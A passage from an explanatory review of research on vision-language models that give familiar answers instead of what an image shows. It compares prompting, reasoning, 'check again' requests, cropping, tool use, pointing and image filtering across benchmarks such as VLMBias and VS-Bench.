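The imbalance remained when Gavrikov and colleagues had another language model repeatedly write new prompts, with feedback on how each one had performed. For LLaVA-NeXT-7B and InternVL-Chat 1.1, the resulting prompts beat the handwritten ones at producing texture answers but only matched them at producing shape answers. Prompting could lower InternVL-Chat 1.1's share of shape answers to 49% or raise it to 72%. The search for prompts used the same pictures as the final test, so these figures might not hold for other pictures.

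Even with the best prompts, the models still gave a mix of shape and texture answers. A possible reason is that the feature the model doesn't choose has little influence left by the time it answers. In LLaVA-NeXT-7B, the shape and the texture were the two most likely answers in only 17.7% of cases. People can't switch completely either. When told to ignore the shape and name the texture, they still chose the shape about 70% of the time.

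These pictures differ from the five-legged puma because both answers describe something that is really there. The prompts changed which of two visible features the model reported, which is probably easier than getting it to report a detail it tends to miss.

### Finding the word to remove

Someone who wants to remove a cue has to know which word it is, which isn't necessary for writing a general warning. The user has also usually typed that word already.

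The word that cues a wrong assumption is sometimes obvious. A person who invents a game in which three in a row loses knows that "winner" suggests the wrong player, and the author of a puzzle in which red means "go" could use symbols without a customary meaning. But someone who asks about a photograph of a puma has no reason to suspect the word "puma". Words that seem harmless can also be cues, like "favourable" in the board games. The only sure way to find these words is to change the wording one word at a time on questions with known answers.

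Routinely leaving the subject's name out of questions would avoid part of the problem, and it seems to reduce accuracy very little. The five commercial models in VLMBias made no mistakes on the unaltered pictures, even though those questions didn't name the subject. A program could also replace names before a question reaches the model, but none of these experiments tested that.

However, a question sometimes needs a name to tell the model what to look at. If a photograph shows an Adidas shoe beside a Nike shoe, "How many stripes are on the logo?" could refer to either logo. The question can instead give the shoe's position, as VLMBias does with "the left shoe", which identifies the logo without mentioning a brand famous for three stripes.

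## Does asking the model to reason or look again help?

Asking a vision-language model to reason before it answers helps with mathematics but often hurts counting, and longer reasoning helps only up to a point. Asking it to look at the image again can help a great deal, but mainly when the user sends the request as a new message. When the model itself writes "let me check the image again", it often carries on as before.

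Requests to reason and requests to look again are easy to confuse. For the five-legged puma, "Think step by step, then give the number" asks the model to reason before answering, and "Think for longer" asks for more reasoning. The model can do both without going back to the picture, because both require only text. "Look at the picture again" asks it to use the picture a second time.

### Reasoning before the answer

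Whether reasoning before answering helps depends on the task. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought answers on 12 kinds of task, using 14 models without special training in reasoning. Reasoning first raised scores by an average of 6.1% on mathematics, 4.9% on questions about several images and 2.9% on science. It lowered them by 4.8% on counting objects and 4.6% on locating them. In separate tests of spatial questions, Kancheti and colleagues found that reasoning first also lowered open models' scores, but by less on average.

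A likely reason is that in a mathematics problem, the model still has much to work out in words after reading a few values off the picture. Counting consists almost entirely of reading the picture, so extra written steps mostly add chances for error.

The order of answer and explanation can also matter. Mousi, Dalvi and colleagues (2026), in *Once Correct, Still Wrong*, had models judge statements about 9,990 photographs from 17 countries in the Middle East and North Africa. Each photograph comes with one true statement and two false but plausible ones. For a picture of a khanjar, a traditional dagger, the false statements call it a ceremonial sword and a hunting knife. The researchers used three prompt formats:

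- **Verdict only:** The model answers "true" or "false".
- **Answer, then evidence:** The model gives its verdict first and then justifies it from the picture.
- **Reasoning first:** The model writes out its thinking steps and then gives its verdict.

The main measure is the counterfactual hallucination rate. Among photographs whose true statement the model judged correctly, it is the share for which the model misjudged at least one false statement. The table shows this rate in percent, and lower is better. Fanar-Oryx and AIN are models with extra training in Arabic.

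| Model | Language | Verdict only | Answer, then evidence | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-32B | English | 10 | 8 | 12 |
| Gemma-3-27B | English | 19 | 18 | 16 |
| Fanar-Oryx | English | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| AIN | English | 14 | 11 | 25 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | Standard Arabic | 14 | 11 | 15 |
| Gemma-3-27B | Standard Arabic | 30 | 27 | 23 |
| Fanar-Oryx | Standard Arabic | 14 | 11 | 34 |
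| AIN | Standard Arabic | 55 | 35 | 66 |

Reasoning first gave the worst rate for three of the four models and the best for Gemma-3. The differences were large only for the two Arabic-focused models. For Qwen3-VL-32B, the order changed the rate by just four points.

A model writes from left to right, so evidence it gives after a verdict can't affect that verdict. The benefit of asking for evidence afterwards must have come from the instruction itself, which perhaps made the models stricter. Fanar-Oryx fits this explanation, since in Arabic it also accepted fewer true statements (64% instead of 74%). AIN improved more clearly, rejecting 77% of the false Arabic statements instead of 60%, while its accuracy on true ones fell by only three points.

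Formatting errors may explain some of AIN's poor results when it reasoned before answering. In Arabic, it did much worse on both true and false statements, and Mousi and colleagues counted every reply in the wrong format as an error. Longer replies have more chances to break the format.

### The star anise in the biryani

Mousi and colleagues illustrate the harm of reasoning first with a photograph of chicken biryani and the statement that star anise is common in Middle Eastern cuisine and visible in the dish. When Qwen3-VL-32B gave its verdict first, it accepted the statement and pointed to the pods among the rice. When it reasoned first, it identified the same pods but concluded that star anise belongs more to South and East Asian cooking, and rejected the statement.

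The researchers conclude that reasoning led the model to judge what is typical instead of what the picture shows. That is a fair description, but the statement makes two claims, and the model rejected the one about cuisine, which no photograph can settle. Their other two examples are also debatable. In one, the model decides that a patterned ceiling is more prominent than the lanterns hanging from it. People disagreed about such cases too. In a check of 15% of the photographs, pairs of annotators agreed on whether a statement was correct only about 78% of the time.

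All three examples show a model rejecting a true statement, whereas the hallucination rate in the table counts errors on false statements. For someone writing a prompt, the biryani case is mainly a reason to ask about one thing at a time. A question like "Is star anise visible in this dish?" is only about what the picture shows.

### Reasoning for longer

Thinking models vary widely in how much they write before answering. Vo and colleagues found that o3 used no reasoning tokens, the pieces of text that make up a chain of thought, for 36.1% of the VLMBias questions. They also grouped the answers of o3, o4-mini and Grok-4 by the number of reasoning tokens. Accuracy rose with length to a peak of about 40% and then fell. The bias rate kept falling, so when the models wrote the most, they gave the familiar answer less often but made more mistakes of other kinds.

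This correlation across different questions doesn't show that extra thinking lowers accuracy. Models may reason longer on harder questions, which would produce the decline even if the reasoning helped. The rise may also be partly misleading, because the curves combine all seven domains and thinking models did far better on chess pieces than on animals or logos. If listing the pieces on a board takes a few hundred tokens, chess alone could raise the middle of the curve.

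A better test is to interrupt the same chain of thought at several points. Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *More Thought, Less Accuracy?*, did this with three open thinking models. They stopped the reasoning at a comma, full stop or line break, asked for an immediate answer, and compared accuracy at each stage. Early reasoning helped on all four benchmarks, but the gains levelled off. On the two benchmarks that depend most on visual detail, MMStar and HallusionBench, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak, losing most of the earlier gain.

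The researchers also had GPT-5 classify the mistakes made by one model, Vision-R1. Misreadings of the picture made up 55% and faulty logic 33%. Most of the misreadings disappeared at some earlier stopping point, so the model had often been right before it went wrong. But that result overstates what stopping early could achieve, because a mistake counted as recoverable if any stopping point gave the right answer. On a yes-or-no question, a model that wavers will be right at some point by chance, and a user wouldn't know when to stop it.

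Tian and colleagues blame what they call visual forgetting. In an example from a geometry benchmark, the share of attention on the image fell steadily to near zero as the reasoning grew longer. Some decline is expected, because the same total attention is spread over more text. To test whether the decline matters, the researchers interrupted the reasoning at four points and, at each one, inserted either a focus prompt, such as "I have to look back", or the image itself. The table gives mean accuracy on four benchmarks, in percent.

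| Model | No interruption | Focus prompt | Image inserted again |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLAA-Thinker-7B | 49.1 | 49.7 | 50.6 |
| Vision-R1-7B | 50.4 | 51.0 | 51.7 |

Both interruptions immediately raised attention to the image, but accuracy rose by only about 0.6 points with the focus prompt and 1.4 with the image. Fading attention therefore seems to cause some errors, and reminding the model in words corrects few of them. A third model, trained for the study with a reward for correctly judging statements about the image in the middle of its reasoning, averaged 53.8% on the same benchmarks, but its training also differed from the other two models' in other ways.

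### The model's own "let me check"

Thinking models often write that they will look at the picture again, but these remarks become rarer as the reasoning goes on. Jin and colleagues divided chains of thought into ten equal parts and had GPT-4.1 mark where each model expressed doubt. Doubts about the reasoning were most common around the middle, while doubts about the picture declined steadily. When they covered essential parts of the pictures with a mosaic, the models expressed more doubts of both kinds but still seldom declined to answer.

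Shi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Are VLMs Seeing or Just Saying?*, tested directly whether such a remark leads to a second look. Their benchmark, VS-Bench, has 800 pairs of nearly identical pictures, mostly diagrams, charts and other exam-style material. The two pictures in a pair have different answers to the same question. The test has three steps:

1. The model reasons about one picture, for example a diagram with an angle of 60°.
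2. The researchers replace it with the other picture, in which the angle is 50°.
3. They add a remark that begins "Wait, let me check the figure again" to the model's own reasoning and let it continue.

The model processes everything afresh after the swap, so only the text about the old picture remains. If the model looked again, it would find 50° and correct its answer. The differences are easy to see, and five volunteers who examined 50 pairs each found all of them.

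All 15 open models did much worse after the picture was swapped. Thinking models were generally the most affected. The thinking version of ERNIE-4.5-VL fell from 79.9% to 19.6%, and Qwen3-VL-32B lost 48.3 points in its thinking version and 17.9 in its ordinary one. Rewording the remark in ten ways made little difference. Even when the new picture was unrelated to the old one, the thinking version of Qwen3-VL-235B noticed the change only 35.6% of the time.

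### A message from the user

The result changed when the request came from the user. Shi and colleagues ended the model's reply after its reasoning and added a new user message: "Check the image again and re-examine." They kept the picture and the earlier reasoning the same. They also tried a few other additions to find out why the message worked. The table shows accuracy in percent for the thinking versions of two models.

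| Addition after the swap | Qwen3-VL-8B | Qwen3-VL-235B |
|---|---|---|
| "Let me check" in the model's reasoning | 36.6 | 34.1 |
| An alarm about an image mismatch in the model's reasoning | 43.3 | 47.8 |
| An empty user message | 33.3 | 37.9 |
| "Check the image again" as a user message | 67.5 | 85.4 |
| No swap | 76.0 | 88.8 |

An empty message had almost no effect, so a new turn alone is not enough. An alarm in the model's own reasoning, stating outright that the image did not match, helped only somewhat. The larger model came close to its normal accuracy only when a new turn contained a clear request. The ordinary versions also improved, from 46.6% to 58.2% for the smaller model and from 61.3% to 77.9% for the larger one.

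One plausible explanation is that training teaches a model to continue its own text consistently and to respond to a user's message as a new task. The amount of earlier text also matters. On one set of geometry problems, the larger thinking model's accuracy was 96.5% with none of the earlier reasoning, 58.5% with the first quarter of it, and 22.5% with all of it.

The only commercial model Shi and colleagues tested, Gemini 3 Flash Preview, scored 86.1% after a swap and a user's request, compared with 88.5% normally. They could not test whether it would ignore its own "let me check", because they had no way to insert a remark into its reasoning.

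Asking a model to "check again" might make it abandon a correct answer, but VS-Bench does not test this. The picture had always changed, so a model that took the request as a sign that its answer was wrong would usually have been right. Measuring the effect would require sending the same message with an unchanged picture.

### A false sentence in the reasoning

A model can easily write down something false about a picture and then rely on it. Lyu, Shi and Wang (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Checking*, reproduced this in ten open thinking models. They left the picture unchanged, began the model's chain of thought with one false sentence, for instance that a black cap is red, and let the model continue freely.

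The test used 3,000 questions, divided equally between everyday photographs, charts and images of mathematics problems. Each model was scored only on questions it answered correctly both without an added sentence and with a true one. A wrong answer after a false sentence was therefore unlikely to come from an inability to read the image.

On the photographs, the models recovered and gave the right answer only 49.8% of the time on average. In 46.0% of cases they gave the answer that the false sentence implied. Recovery was just as low on questions that a model normally answered with more than 99% probability. It was better on charts (69.1%) and mathematics (77.6%), where a false number often clashes with other numbers in the picture, whereas in a photograph the wrong color for a cap is as believable as the right one.

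The models recovered from the sentence much more often when a written description replaced the photograph, 86% of the time instead of 50%. They can evidently reject a false statement in their own reasoning, but they seldom use a picture to do it.

Beginning the false sentence with "Looking at the image" lowered recovery further for almost every model. The phrase may suggest that the model has already checked the image. Chains of thought also often begin this way, so the phrase is not a sign that the model looked carefully.

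The effect of a false claim also depended on whether it appeared in the model's reasoning or the user's prompt. When Lyu and colleagues moved it from the reasoning to the prompt, recovery on photographs rose from 17% to 64% for Kimi-VL and from 15% to 62% for ERNIE-4.5-VL, but fell from 84% to 37% for Gemma-4-26B. Some models rely too heavily on their own text and others on the user's, so the risk of including a guess in the question depends on the model.

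### Prompts to check, and over-correction

Lyu and colleagues then added a reminder directly after the false sentence: "Let me check this condition against the image." On photographs, the reminder raised recovery for all ten models, by 2.0 to 15.1 points. On charts and mathematics, the effects were mixed. The table shows chart results for six of the models. The last two columns give accuracy when there was nothing to correct, first with a neutral opening sentence and no reminder, then with a true statement followed by the reminder.

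| Model | Change in recovery (points) | Neutral sentence (%) | True statement and reminder (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-4.5-VL | +29.5 | 95.6 | 88.1 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | +25.4 | 94.2 | 89.6 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | +14.0 | 98.3 | 87.9 |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | +11.6 | 94.8 | 77.6 |
| Gemma-4-26B | −0.9 | 99.5 | 100.0 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | −14.5 | 98.9 | 79.6 |

The reminder made several models abandon true statements. Qwen3.6-35B abandoned many, and it also recovered less often from false ones. The models that gained most were those that had accepted false statements most often without the reminder. Compared with the neutral sentence, ERNIE-4.5-VL gained 29.5 points on false statements and lost 7.5 on true ones. The reminder would improve its accuracy on charts only if more than about 20% of the opening statements were false.

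Fine-tuning worked better. Lyu and colleagues trained two models on examples of reasoning that starts with a false sentence, checks it against the image and reaches the right answer. Control models were trained on the same questions with true opening sentences. The table gives recovery in percent across all three kinds of question, measured on questions not used in training.

| Model | Untrained | Control training | Training on recovery |
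|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | 61.1 | 69.6 | 88.4 |
| MiMo-VL-7B | 70.3 | 58.8 | 85.2 |

The training carried over to false sentences that began with "Looking at the image", even though it had included no such sentences. Accuracy after true statements stayed above 93%, so the trained models did not simply learn to reject every preceding statement. However, all the false sentences in the test came from the same process as those in the training, and the models' spontaneous mistakes may be harder to catch.

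The two studies differ on whether increasing attention to the image helps. Shi and colleagues found that a user's request raised attention to the image about twice as much as the model's own remark did. Artificially doubling the attention weights on the image raised the smaller thinking model's accuracy after a swap from 36.6% to 54.8%. Lyu and colleagues doubled the same kind of weights in two other models, and recovery changed by between −2.7 and +4.7 points. Their models had usually been attending to the right object but still accepted the false sentence.

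Both results could be correct. After a long chain of thought, a model may use the picture so little that paying more attention to it helps. With a single false sentence at the start, the model still uses the picture but doesn't compare it with the sentence. The studies also used different models, which may explain the disagreement more simply.

### Why double-checking did little for the puma

A user's request to check again restored nearly all of the lost accuracy in Qwen3-VL-235B, the largest VS-Bench model. VLMBias also asked models to double-check after their first answer, but their accuracy rose by only 2.70 points. The models' accuracy on a first look probably explains most of the difference. Qwen3-VL-235B answers about nine in ten VS-Bench questions correctly when it starts fresh, so it only has to stop relying on its earlier text. The VLMBias models were right 17% of the time on a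 first look, and they mostly answered "four" again when they took a second look at the puma.

A request to look again can therefore correct a mistake that comes from the model's earlier text, but it does little to correct a visual assumption. A user can tell the two apart by asking the same question in a new conversation. If the answer changes, the earlier text was probably responsible, and the new conversation has already solved the problem. Starting a new conversation may even work better than asking the model to check. The ordinary version of Qwen3-VL-8B reached 58.2% after a swap and a user's request, compared with 69.1% with no earlier reasoning.

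Timing probably also matters. In the study by Lyu and colleagues, placing the neutral sentence "Let me carefully examine the image to answer the question" at the very start of the reasoning raised average accuracy on all the photographs from 81.7% to 84.8%, even though the sentence was in the model's own voice. The model had not yet reached a conclusion to justify. The similar remark in VS-Bench came after a complete chain of thought and failed. No experiment has tested the same reminder at both the beginning and the end with everything else unchanged.

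It may also help to name what the model should check. "Let me check this condition against the image" refers to a particular claim, and it improved recovery on photographs in every model, while the vaguer remark in VS-Bench left all 15 models far below their normal accuracy. The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, though. Naming the parts also doesn't always help much. Asking the VLMBias models to locate each leg before counting raised accuracy by less than a point, because the models listed the four legs they expected. For the puma, a more promising follow-up would name a place instead of a part: "Look at the underside of the body between the front and hind legs. Does anything there reach the ground?" The model can't answer that by listing the usual legs, and the question contains no number to copy. None of these studies tested this kind of follow-up.

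## How do prompts compare with tools, altered images and training?

Changing the picture usually helps more than changing the prompt. On VLMBias, removing the background raised the mean accuracy of five models from 2025 by 21.09 points, while telling them to rely only on the image raised it by 1.87 points. But most of the stronger remedies need extra resources, such as a program that finds the legs or a model with special training. Several of the largest gains also come from tasks in which no assumption misleads the model, so they may not carry over to the five-legged puma.

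### Remedies on the same benchmark

VLMBias offers the fairest comparison, because Vo and colleagues tried several remedies on the same altered pictures.

| Remedy | Models | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rely only on the image | Five commercial models | 17.05 | 18.92 |
| Request to double-check | Five commercial models | 17.05 | 19.75 |
| Background removed | Five commercial models | 17.05 | 38.14 |
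| Image tools | o4-mini | 23.18 | 25.08 |
| Training to point at objects | Three open models | No matched baseline | 36.02 |

The tool experiment used only the largest version of each picture. o4-mini does slightly better on these, so its baseline in that experiment is higher than the 20.25% it scores across all sizes.

### Removing the background

For the animals, the researchers used a program to separate the subject from its background and cropped the picture to the legs. In the puma picture, this removed both the head and the landscape, leaving little to identify the animal. For the flags and the other drawn pictures, they used code to remove the familiar setting or replace it with a different one.

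Accuracy improved for all five models, by 12.29 points (o4-mini) to 25.95 points (Claude Sonnet 3.7). The mean bias rate fell from 75.70% to 35.12%, a drop about twice as large as the gain in accuracy. On balance, roughly half of the familiar answers that disappeared became correct, and the rest became other wrong numbers.

The published scores for these five models cover only altered pictures. A separate test on the small model LLaVA-OneVision-S suggests that cropping can reduce accuracy. On a mix of four- and five-legged mammals, cropping to the legs cut the share of "four" answers for the five-legged ones from 99.43% to 78.30%, but overall accuracy fell from 49.71% to 41.95%. If half of the animals were normal, the model's accuracy on those must have dropped from about 99% to no more than 84%.

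The person cropping the picture must know that the question is about legs, but not that the animal has an extra one. Cropping therefore requires no more advance knowledge than a task-specific heuristic does, and a user with a single photograph can do it by hand.

### Tools that the model rarely uses

Some chatbots can run Python code to crop and enlarge a picture. With these tools, o4-mini gained only 1.90 points on VLMBias. It used them on 29.66% of the questions, and its accuracy on those questions was 51.59%.

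The questions on which o4-mini used its tools are not a random sample, because tool use was left to the model. The results therefore don't show that it would score about 50% if it always used tools.

| Subject | Questions with tool use (%) | Accuracy on those questions (%) | Accuracy on all questions, tools available (%) | Accuracy on all questions, no tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 39.56 | 8.33 | 3.30 | 0.00 |
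| Logos | 10.87 | 68.75 | 15.63 | 13.24 |
| Flags | 38.75 | 60.00 | 21.57 | 18.75 |
| Chess pieces | 37.50 | 75.00 | 51.04 | 53.12 |
| Game boards | 26.79 | 53.33 | 14.06 | 5.36 |
| Optical illusions | 6.82 | 76.47 | 52.08 | 50.38 |
| Patterned grids | 47.32 | 19.23 | 17.86 | 21.43 |

On chess pieces, o4-mini was right 75% of the time when it used tools, but its overall accuracy was slightly lower than without them. It probably used the tools mostly on boards it would have counted correctly anyway. Game boards are better evidence that tools can help, because accuracy rose by almost nine points and nearly all the correct answers came from questions with tool use. On the animals, the model used tools fairly often but still got more than nine in ten of those questions wrong.

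A better test is to stop a model just as it requests a crop, then compare its answers with and without that crop. *When Should a VLM Look?* (2026) reports this experiment on V*, a benchmark about tiny details in large photographs. One model, trained to use crops by imitating examples, scored 75.4% with or without the crop. For a second model, trained with rewards for correct final answers, the crop lowered accuracy from 77.5% to 76.4%. For a third, CounterCredit, trained with rewards for crops that were both needed and used, the crop raised accuracy from 78.5% to 85.3%. Telling a model to use tools more often may therefore achieve little if its answers don't depend on what the tools return.

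### Training a model to point

Some open models learn to mark objects with coordinates when they count. Vo and colleagues tested three of them: Moondream-2B and two sizes of Molmo. Moondream's counting function returns only a list of points, and the researchers took its length as the answer, so the model could not state a remembered number. With just 2 billion parameters, Moondream answered correctly for 74.36% of the altered animals, while the commercial models averaged 2.12%.

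The pointing models do not have this advantage on every subject. On the patterned grids, the three averaged 6.15% accuracy, well below the commercial models' 22.44%. Only the commercial models were tested on unaltered pictures, so the pointing models' accuracy on normal pumas is unclear.

The Molmo models point in some answers and not in others, and the wording of the question has a large effect. When the question began with "How many", they pointed 38.87% of the time and answered 29.49% correctly. When it told them to "count" the same parts, they pointed 63.18% of the time and answered 45.29% correctly. The same change in wording raised the commercial models' accuracy by only 1.20 percentage points, and asking those models to locate each leg before counting raised it by less than one. A prompt therefore seems able to trigger a trained skill but not to make up for missing training.

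Other kinds of training have had mixed results. Fine-tuning on scenes with reversed roles and on recovering from false sentences generally beat prompting, but training on a single game rule in VLM-Fix made models worse under the opposite rule. The simplest way to benefit from training may be to switch to a newer model. The best VLMBias score in early 2026 was 80.6%, far higher than any remedy achieved on 2025 models.

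### A system prompt that assigns the tools

A prompt can also direct how a model uses its tools. In their contest entry, Wang and Wang gave Google's Gemini Flash models a few general tools for drawing lines and shapes, cropping, and placing two crops side by side. In the system prompt, they told the model to classify the question, for example as one about size or straightness, and recommended a sequence of tools for each class. Each tool produced a new picture, and the model could still return to earlier ones.

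In the Hering illusion, for example, a pattern of radiating lines makes two straight lines look bowed. Wang and Wang prompt the model to draw a straight line at the same height as one of them, crop the area containing the original and drawn lines, and check whether they diverge. According to the tool logs, the model largely followed these instructions. They report similar accuracy on the validation and test pictures, including unfamiliar variants, but publish no accuracy figures and no comparison without the system prompt.

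They describe three ways in which the models still failed:

- **A preference for the textbook answer.** The models tended to say that the illusion held, whether or not someone had altered the picture.
- **Correct evidence, wrong conclusion.** The model usually drew the reference line in the right place. Even when the other line clearly curved away from it, the model often answered that the line was straight.
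- **Sensitivity to compression.** Saving a picture as a JPEG can slightly change its colours and leave a grey fringe where two areas meet. The models sometimes took the fringe for a real boundary, or the change in colour for a real difference.

The second failure is the most discouraging for prompting, because the model followed the procedure and still gave the remembered answer. A separate difficulty arose with colours, when a tool returned two almost identical colour codes and the model called the colours "effectively the same". Wang and Wang count this as a mistake, but compression can produce a difference that small between two identical colours, so a written rule about which differences to ignore would have to account for how the file was saved.

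### Lines and numbers on the picture

Some methods pair a short instruction with marks that do not depend on the image's content. In *Visual Structures Helps Visual Reasoning*, Izadi, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2025) drew three horizontal lines across each picture, numbered the four resulting rows, and told the model to scan the picture in order. The table shows percent accuracy on counting tasks.

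| Model | Flat drawings, plain | Flat drawings, lines and instruction | Photographs, plain | Photographs, lines and instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.00 | 38.83 | 29.82 | 35.65 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.50 | 10.67 | 2.09 | 6.42 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 6.33 | 19.10 | 29.22 | 31.65 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 5.83 | 40.83 | 18.91 | 17.29 |

The gains were much smaller on photographs, and Qwen lost accuracy there. Its result on the drawings is also less impressive because its accuracy varied so much with the number of objects. With the lines, Qwen was right 45%, 59% and 77% of the time for 12, 16 and 20 objects, but only 13% and 10% for 14 and 18. Those first three scores are all for multiples of four, and the picture has four rows. The model may have assumed that every row held the same number of objects, in which case the lines gave it a new visual assumption. But its score of 41% for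 10 objects doesn't fit this explanation.

Prompting with text alone was less reliable. Asking GPT-4o to think step by step raised its accuracy on the flat drawings from 12% to about 25%, but lowered it from 15% to about 5% on three-dimensional scenes. When the task was to describe every object, telling GPT-4o to divide the picture into four rows worked less well without the drawn lines. In a separate comparison on counting, numbering the rows raised GPT-4o's score from 19.14% to 31.55%, compared with 16.85% for the plain picture.

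Izadi and colleagues changed the picture and the prompt together, so their counting results do not measure the effect of the scanning instruction alone. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reference Gap*, kept the prompt fixed and changed only the marks. Their benchmark, ReGap-Bench, has 1,000 drawn scenes in five tasks, such as counting the triangles among other shapes. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 mini.

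Printing a number beside every shape raised counting accuracy by 11.3 points on average. Shading the shapes added only 1.7 points, and a grid lowered accuracy by 4.1. The right marks depend on the task, since shading and grids both helped when models had to rank shapes by size. Numbering still helped larger models, adding between 9.0 and 23.5 points across six Qwen3-VL models with 2 to 235 billion parameters.

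These errors mostly come from losing track of shapes rather than from a visual assumption. On the plain pictures, Claude Opus 4.7 counted all the shapes correctly in 96.5% of scenes and identified single shapes correctly 95.9% of the time, but it counted the requested kind of shape correctly in only 72.0% of scenes. Numbering the shapes lets a model refer to "shape 7" instead of "the one on the upper left", so it is less likely to count a shape twice.

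Numbering the puma's legs would give away the answer, because whoever adds the numbers must already have found the fifth leg. This problem doesn't arise when every shape in an image is numbered and the question is how many are triangles.

Chen and colleagues also turned their findings into written rules for when an agent based on GPT-5.5 should add numbers, grid lines or shading to a map, and when it should leave the map alone. The agent drew marks for 57 of 100 map questions. Accuracy rose from 63.7% to 70.1% on the 41 questions with numbering and stayed at 86.0% on the 43 without marks. Over all 100 questions, it rose by about four points. The sample is small, but here a text prompt helped the model choose a suitable change to the picture.

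### Showing the model less detail

An image can also become easier when it contains less detail. Han, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Less Detail, Better Answers*, combined this idea with tools and written guidance in a method called Degradation-Driven Prompting. For an illusion, it works in three steps:

1. A model smooths the picture slightly and classifies the question.
2. It shrinks the picture to about 150 pixels on the longer side and uses tools such as crops, masks and reference lines.
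3. It shrinks the result to 80 pixels at most and answers with the help of instructions written for that class of question.

On the first task of the DataCV contest, this raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 66.19% to 86.19% on altered illusions and from 89.52% to 95.71% on originals. In VI-Probe, by contrast, the instruction and the drawn marks usually raised accuracy on one kind of picture and lowered it on the other.

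The contest results don't show how much the wording contributed. Han and colleagues removed one part of the method at a time on V*, where the full method scored 89.3% and Gemini 3 Pro alone scored 58.6%. Accuracy fell by 3.4 points without the specially written prompts, 5.5 without the visual tools and 8.7 without blurring the areas around the target. They did not test the prompts alone. Because detail was reduced only around the target, the 8.7 points are not evidence that shrinking a whole picture to 80 pixels helps. One passage in the paper gives 65.8% for the full method, which conflicts with its tables.

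Shrinking an image is risky when the answer depends on a small part. At 80 pixels, a puma's extra leg might be only a few pixels wide. On VLMBias, the models averaged 15.43% accuracy on pictures 384 pixels across and 18.28% on pictures 1,152 pixels across.

### Why squinting works for hidden letters

The largest gain comes from pictures that hide a letter, digit or Chinese character in a street scene or a noisy texture. People can read the character by squinting or stepping back. Tu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SMSP*, imitate this by giving the model the original picture and three simplified copies. They make each copy in two steps:

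1. They split the picture into wave patterns and discard the fine ones. In a picture 1,000 pixels wide, the strongest filter keeps only patterns that repeat up to 12 times across it, and the weakest keeps up to 50.
2. They shrink the filtered picture to between 10% and 40% of its original width and place it on a white background of the original size.

The strongest filter reveals large characters, and the weakest preserves small ones. In the prompt, Tu and colleagues explained that all four pictures show the same hidden content. They also tried a text-only version, in which they told the model to imagine squinting and viewing the picture from far away. The table shows accuracy in percent.

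| Model | Scenes: plain | Scenes: told to imagine squinting | Scenes: SMSP | Textures: plain | Textures: told to imagine squinting | Textures: SMSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 3.8 | 3.9 | 77.2 | 16.7 | 17.5 | 87.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.2 | 6.1 | 56.6 | 25.8 | 24.0 | 73.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 | 50.2 | 9.3 | 9.6 | 62.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 3.5 | 5.2 | 41.9 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 58.6 |

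SMSP raised Qwen3-VL-8B from 13.0% to 84.0% across both kinds of picture, while asking the model to imagine squinting achieved almost nothing. A model can't blur the vectors it has already received from the vision encoder by describing a squint. Fine-tuning raised Qwen3-VL-4B from 11.6% to only 22.9%, compared with 77.9% for SMSP, and hardly helped with other hidden patterns.

This remedy suits the hidden-character task unusually well. The character is made of broad shapes and the distraction is fine detail, so one filter can remove the distraction and keep the answer. The same filter might not help with a puma that has an extra leg, because the blurred animal would still look like a puma and the extra leg might disappear. The model also has little prior knowledge to override in the hidden-character task, because a street scene gives it no reason to expect a particular letter.

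Keeping the original picture protects performance on ordinary images. With all four pictures, Qwen3-VL-8B lost 1.0 and 3.0 points on two standard benchmarks and gained 1.0 on a third. Without the original, its accuracy on one of these benchmarks fell from 47.5% to 5.0%.

### Gains, costs and risks

The gains below come from different tasks and models, so their sizes are not directly comparable.

| Remedy | Gain on its own test (points) | Cost | What someone must know in advance | Effect on ordinary images |
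|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction to rely only on the image | 1.9 (VLMBias) | One sentence | Nothing | Large losses on original illusions with a similar instruction |
| Background removal | 21.1 (VLMBias) | A crop or a program | Which part matters | Probable loss in one small model |
| Optional image tools | 1.9 (VLMBias, o4-mini) | Extra time | Nothing | Not known |
| Lines and scanning instruction | 26.8 (flat drawings, GPT-4o) | Very low | That the task involves many objects | +5.8 for GPT-4o and −1.6 for Qwen on photographs |
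| Numbering | 11.3 (ReGap-Bench) | A program that finds every item | Where the items are | Not known for photographs |
| Degradation-Driven Prompting | 13.1 (contest, both kinds of illusion) | Several model calls and tools | The kinds of question to expect | +6.2 on original illusions |
| SMSP | 71.0 (hidden characters, Qwen3-VL-8B) | Four pictures instead of one, about a third more time | That the picture may hide something | −3.0 to +1.0 on standard tests |

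### When to try a prompt first

Changing the prompt is the sensible first choice when the question itself is part of the problem. Adding a familiar name to the VLMBias questions lowered the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini by an average of 4.75 points, and such a name is easy to delete. Changing "how many" to "count" is just as easy, and it may help with a model that has learned to point.

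Changing the prompt's wording is also a sensible first step when the model can detect the relevant details but needs a method for relating them, as was apparently the case for GPT-5.5 with misleading photographs. A developer who doesn't know what users will ask has few other options, because cropping and numbering both depend on the question.

For a small or hidden detail, changing the picture first is better. A user who doubts the answer about the puma can crop the photograph to the legs and, without naming the animal, ask the model to count them. VLMBias tested much the same combination, and models from 2025 still got most answers wrong, so an important count also needs a person to check it.
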